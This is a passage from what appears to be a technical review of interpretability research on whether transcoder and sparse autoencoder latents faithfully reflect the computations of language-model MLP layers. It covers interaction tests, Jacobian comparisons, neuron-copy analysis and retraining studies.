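In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ran a similar test on Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On each prompt they took the 16 strongest autoencoder latents at one layer, removed random subsets of their contributions, and measured a behavior such as subject–verb agreement. They fitted an additive model, which sums the effects of single latents, and a pairwise model, which also has a term for each pair, and checked both on held-out subsets. The additive model left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of language model, layer and behavior, though often very little. In all 18 main settings, the pair terms improved the ranking of held-out subsets, and they raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

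If a behavior were a single AND gate of two latents, each kept with probability 1/2, the additive model would leave a third of the variance unexplained, because the AND has a variance of 3/16 and its interaction term has a variance of 1/16. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median unexplained share was about 2%.

Ma and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything after the chosen layer, and one gate among 16 latents contributes little to the variance, so their result isn't evidence that MLP layers have few gates. Their procedure is still useful because it averages over random subsets of latents. An interaction term can depend on which other features are present, since a third feature may already have pushed a neuron over its threshold. Replacing the behavior with the MLP layer's output along one decoder direction would turn their method into the interaction test.

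*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures interactions between latents inside the MLP layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers' activations together. For each neuron, the method finds the latent that contributes most to the neuron's input and counts the other latents' contributions as interactions with that latent. This gives a crude upper bound, because the method would count these contributions even for a neuron that stays on regardless of which latents are present. Such a neuron is linear over those inputs, so it has no interaction term.

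### Graded inputs

The interaction test uses only four inputs, and two functions can agree on those and differ in between. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) uses a stricter standard. Inputs a and b don't interact if, for all their values, the function is the sum of one part that doesn't depend on a and another that doesn't depend on b. A transcoder can meet this standard at the four test inputs and fail it elsewhere.

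The three-latent solution for a layer that only adds, with its "both" latent, is an example. With both features at the same strength, the outputs along u + v are:

| Strength of a and b | Original layer | Transcoder with a "both" latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Scaling the two contributions up and down distinguishes this transcoder from a correct one. The layer's output rises steadily from zero, while the transcoder's stays flat until the contributions reach half their original size and then rises twice as fast as the layer's. For a real gate, the layer's output would also stay flat at first, and the test would be whether it starts rising at the same scale as the transcoder's.

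It is hard to decide which inputs to test. Some features, such as the strength of a sentiment, naturally vary by degree, but a word is either "Michael" or not, and a half-strength "Michael" may never reach the layer in ordinary text. A mismatch on such an input is evidence that the latent and the layer use different mechanisms, though the difference may never cause a wrong prediction. Small changes to the inputs can also miss a gate that large ones reveal. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the effects became closer to additive in eight of nine settings. JumpReLU latents switch on abruptly at their threshold, so they will differ from the layer near it even when the gate is real.

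### Comparing Jacobians

The transcoder with a "both" latent is wrong in another way at full strength, where its output is exactly right. If a rises slightly above 1, the layer writes slightly more u. The "both" latent writes more u and more v. With one row for each output direction (u, then v) and one column for each input feature (a, then b), the two Jacobians are

Layer: [1 0; 0 1]  Transcoder: [1 1; 1 1]

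where the semicolon separates the rows. A researcher can see this difference without leaving the training data.

For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the neurons that are on. Each contributes the outer product of its output column and its input row, which is the matrix of all products of an output weight with an input weight. Olah argues that this makes the Jacobian a natural standard form of the layer's weights. Reordering the neurons, or doubling one neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the function or its Jacobian. The Jacobian also shows which neurons are on together, because it varies from input to input. A transcoder's Jacobian is the same kind of sum over its active latents, with d_j and e_j in place of the neuron's weights.

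The interaction term can be computed from Jacobians, which give the slope of the output as a changes. The effect of switching on a is the integral of this slope from a = 0 to a = 1. The interaction term is that integral with b present minus the integral with b absent. If the transcoder's slopes match the layer's along both paths, their interaction terms match too, but matching at one point on each path doesn't guarantee this.

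Olah proposes adding the mismatch to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between all entries. For Gemma 3 4B, whose activation vectors have 2,560 dimensions, each matrix has about 6.6 million entries on every token, so computing the loss directly would be very expensive. A random vector v avoids that:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖² = average over v of K · ‖J_MLP·v − J_transcoder·v‖²

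J·v is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves in the direction v, and ordinary training software can compute it without building J. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the products of different entries average to zero. Only the squared differences remain, and K is 1. One random vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many tokens.

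In Olah's experiment with the repeated data point, this term mostly removed the memorizing latent, but the latents for the three coordinates involved stayed slightly rotated. The true Jacobian at that point is diagonal because each output depends only on its own coordinate. The memorizing latent had made each output appear to depend on all three.

A transcoder could in principle satisfy the new term without learning the right mechanism. A latent with very large weights and a very negative bias can activate so weakly that it adds almost nothing to the output while still contributing a large slope. For example, a latent with an encoder of length 100, a decoder of length 1 and an activation of 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.01 to the output and a matrix of norm 100 to the Jacobian. A penalty on the size of activations does little to prevent this. Olah notes that researchers have seen similar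 behavior in work on adversarial attacks, where networks learn to manipulate their gradients. He reports that the tanh penalty, which is closer to counting active latents, helps significantly, and suggests penalizing each latent's contribution to the Jacobian if the problem persists.

### Why an exact match is the wrong target

Even a perfect transcoder shouldn't match the layer's Jacobian exactly if the layer computes in superposition. Suppose one feature is present and the layer spreads it over ten neurons that also serve other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the feature and about nine weak ones for the other things those neurons do. The weak components are interference from sharing neurons, so a transcoder shouldn't reproduce them.

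The random-subset layer shows how large this effect can be. In the worked example with 1,000 features, when only a and b are present, the reading of their AND has a slope of 1 for each of them and about 0.1 for each of the other 998 features, because a tenth of the neurons behind the reading also read any given feature. The squared slopes add up to 2 for the features in the gate and about 10 for the absent features. A latent that represents this gate perfectly has slopes of 1 for a and b and 0 for every other feature, so its cosine similarity with the layer's slopes is only about 0.4. A correct latent can therefore score low on a Jacobian test.

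### Comparing latents with neurons

Nobody knows the right gates in a real layer, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder latents with the layer's own neurons. They count a latent as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the weights of the same neuron. A gated neuron has two input directions. When it is strongly active, it responds mainly to their sum if its output is positive and to their difference if its output is negative. The study counts the positive and negative cases as separate units, which gives 20,480 units in a Gemma 3 4B layer.

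They then measured Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between two Jacobians treated as long lists of numbers. For Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that copy neurons scored the same on their own, while the other latents alone scored only about 0.05. Across six Gemma transcoders, the latents that don't copy neurons scored around 0.1 in all but the last few layers. Keeping only the layer's strongest neurons, as many as the transcoder had active latents, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers. This was fairly close to the best possible score for that many latents, so having few active latents doesn't fully explain the transcoders' low scores.

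The comparison favors neurons, though. The layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so the strongest neurons will always account for much of it, even in the random-subset layer, where no neuron corresponds to any one gate. A high score is good evidence that a unit responds to small changes as the layer does, but not that the unit has a single meaning.

### Retraining from another starting point

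A latent that reflects the layer should reappear when the transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching latents between training runs on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and the table groups these matches by whether the recurring latent copies a neuron.

| Transcoder | Recurring latents | Of these, neuron copies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 latents | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| TopK, 256,000 latents | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
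| TopK, 1 million latents | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 latents | 67,000 | at most 13,000 (19%) |

In most of the TopK transcoders, more than half of the recurring latents copied neurons. But the JumpReLU transcoder had only 13,000 neuron copies in total, so at least 54,000 of its latents recurred without copying any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents.

Recurrence across training runs is limited evidence that a conjunction latent matches the layer. Two runs train on the same text and minimize the same loss, so if a conjunction the layer doesn't compute lowers that loss on a common phrase, both runs may learn it. Olah's memorizing latent would probably recur for this reason.

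The team also measured how far each encoder had turned from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the median cosine similarity between the trained and starting directions was near zero for latents that copied neurons and 0.48 for the others. Two unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity of about 0.02, so a substantial part of a typical encoder was left over from initialization. Rare latents get fewer updates, which probably explains some of this, but the study found that firing frequency doesn't fully account for the difference. In a JumpReLU transcoder initialized at the same scale, most latents that ever fire turned away from their starting directions, whether or not they copied neurons.

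When the team initialized each encoder along a neuron's input direction, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. So two transcoders can fit the layer equally well with very different encoders, and we can't tell from the loss alone which set of latents is closer to the layer's own mechanism.

A latent with a leftover random component can still be meaningful, since it can fire on the right tokens if that component adds only a little noise to its input. But readability scores won't show whether a latent has such a component. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

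### Two readings of the phrase latents

These results matter most for the latents that detect two-word phrases. They are the clearest conjunctions that transcoders learn, and single neurons almost never represent them cleanly. The transcoder may learn them because the sparsity penalty favors them, even though the layer doesn't compute them. The Jacobian results are consistent with this, since latents that don't copy neurons hardly match the layer's slopes.

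The other reading is that the layer does compute the gates but spreads each one over many neurons. Small groups of neurons detect phrases well, as Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". If a gate uses a hundred neurons, each partly used for other features, even a perfect latent would score poorly on a first-order test. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found signs that latents which don't copy one neuron often track a small number of neurons. In a Gemma transcoder, when a latent fired, the neuron with the most similar weights was among the 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, against about 1% by chance. This average includes the latents that copy one neuron.

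Their "red" example shows such a combination. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two latents that fired only on "red", and neither was a copy of a neuron. Four neurons together reproduced one latent's decoder with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The team calls the evidence weak, and it comes from one prompt, but it is a plausible case of a transcoder making a real combination of neurons readable.

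The evidence for invention also combines results from different transcoder types and layers. The Jacobian results come from JumpReLU transcoders, while the strongest results on recurrence and initialization come from TopK ones. The Gemma transcoder with the best phrase latents uses JumpReLU, the type in which many latents recur without copying neurons. The retraining experiments used layer 22, but the phrase tests covered the first six layers, where neuron copies are much rarer. Early layers may share neurons more, so few copies would be expected there.

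Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge several of these limits. They tested faithfulness only through first-order slopes, not interventions, and only on JumpReLU transcoders. They studied strong neuron activations on single tokens, so they could miss gates that depend on many weak ones, and they say they have no way to describe diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. The similarity threshold they use to identify neuron copies is fragile because latents keep part of their random starting direction. They used base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text.

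The interaction test could distinguish the two readings. For a phrase latent in an early layer, a researcher would remove each word's contribution from the layer's input and compare the layer's interaction term with the latent's. If the gate existed only in the transcoder, the layer's term would be close to zero, or no larger than for control pairs. If the gate were spread over many neurons, the layer's term would be close to the latent's even though no single neuron resembled it. The result could also fall in between, as in the "Michael Jordan" table, where the latent combines a real gate with the ordinary effects of the two words.

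Running each test on a model with a known answer would show how far to trust it. *Sparse Transformer* provides such a model, a small language model whose MLP neurons are sparse and mostly have one meaning. The study also trained an ordinary dense MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. A transcoder trained on the dense layer should ideally recover the sparse neurons, but they are an imperfect reference because the dense layer only approximates the sparse one. If latents that matched the sparse neurons still had a low Jacobian alignment with the dense layer, the low scores in Gemma would be much weaker evidence of invented gates.
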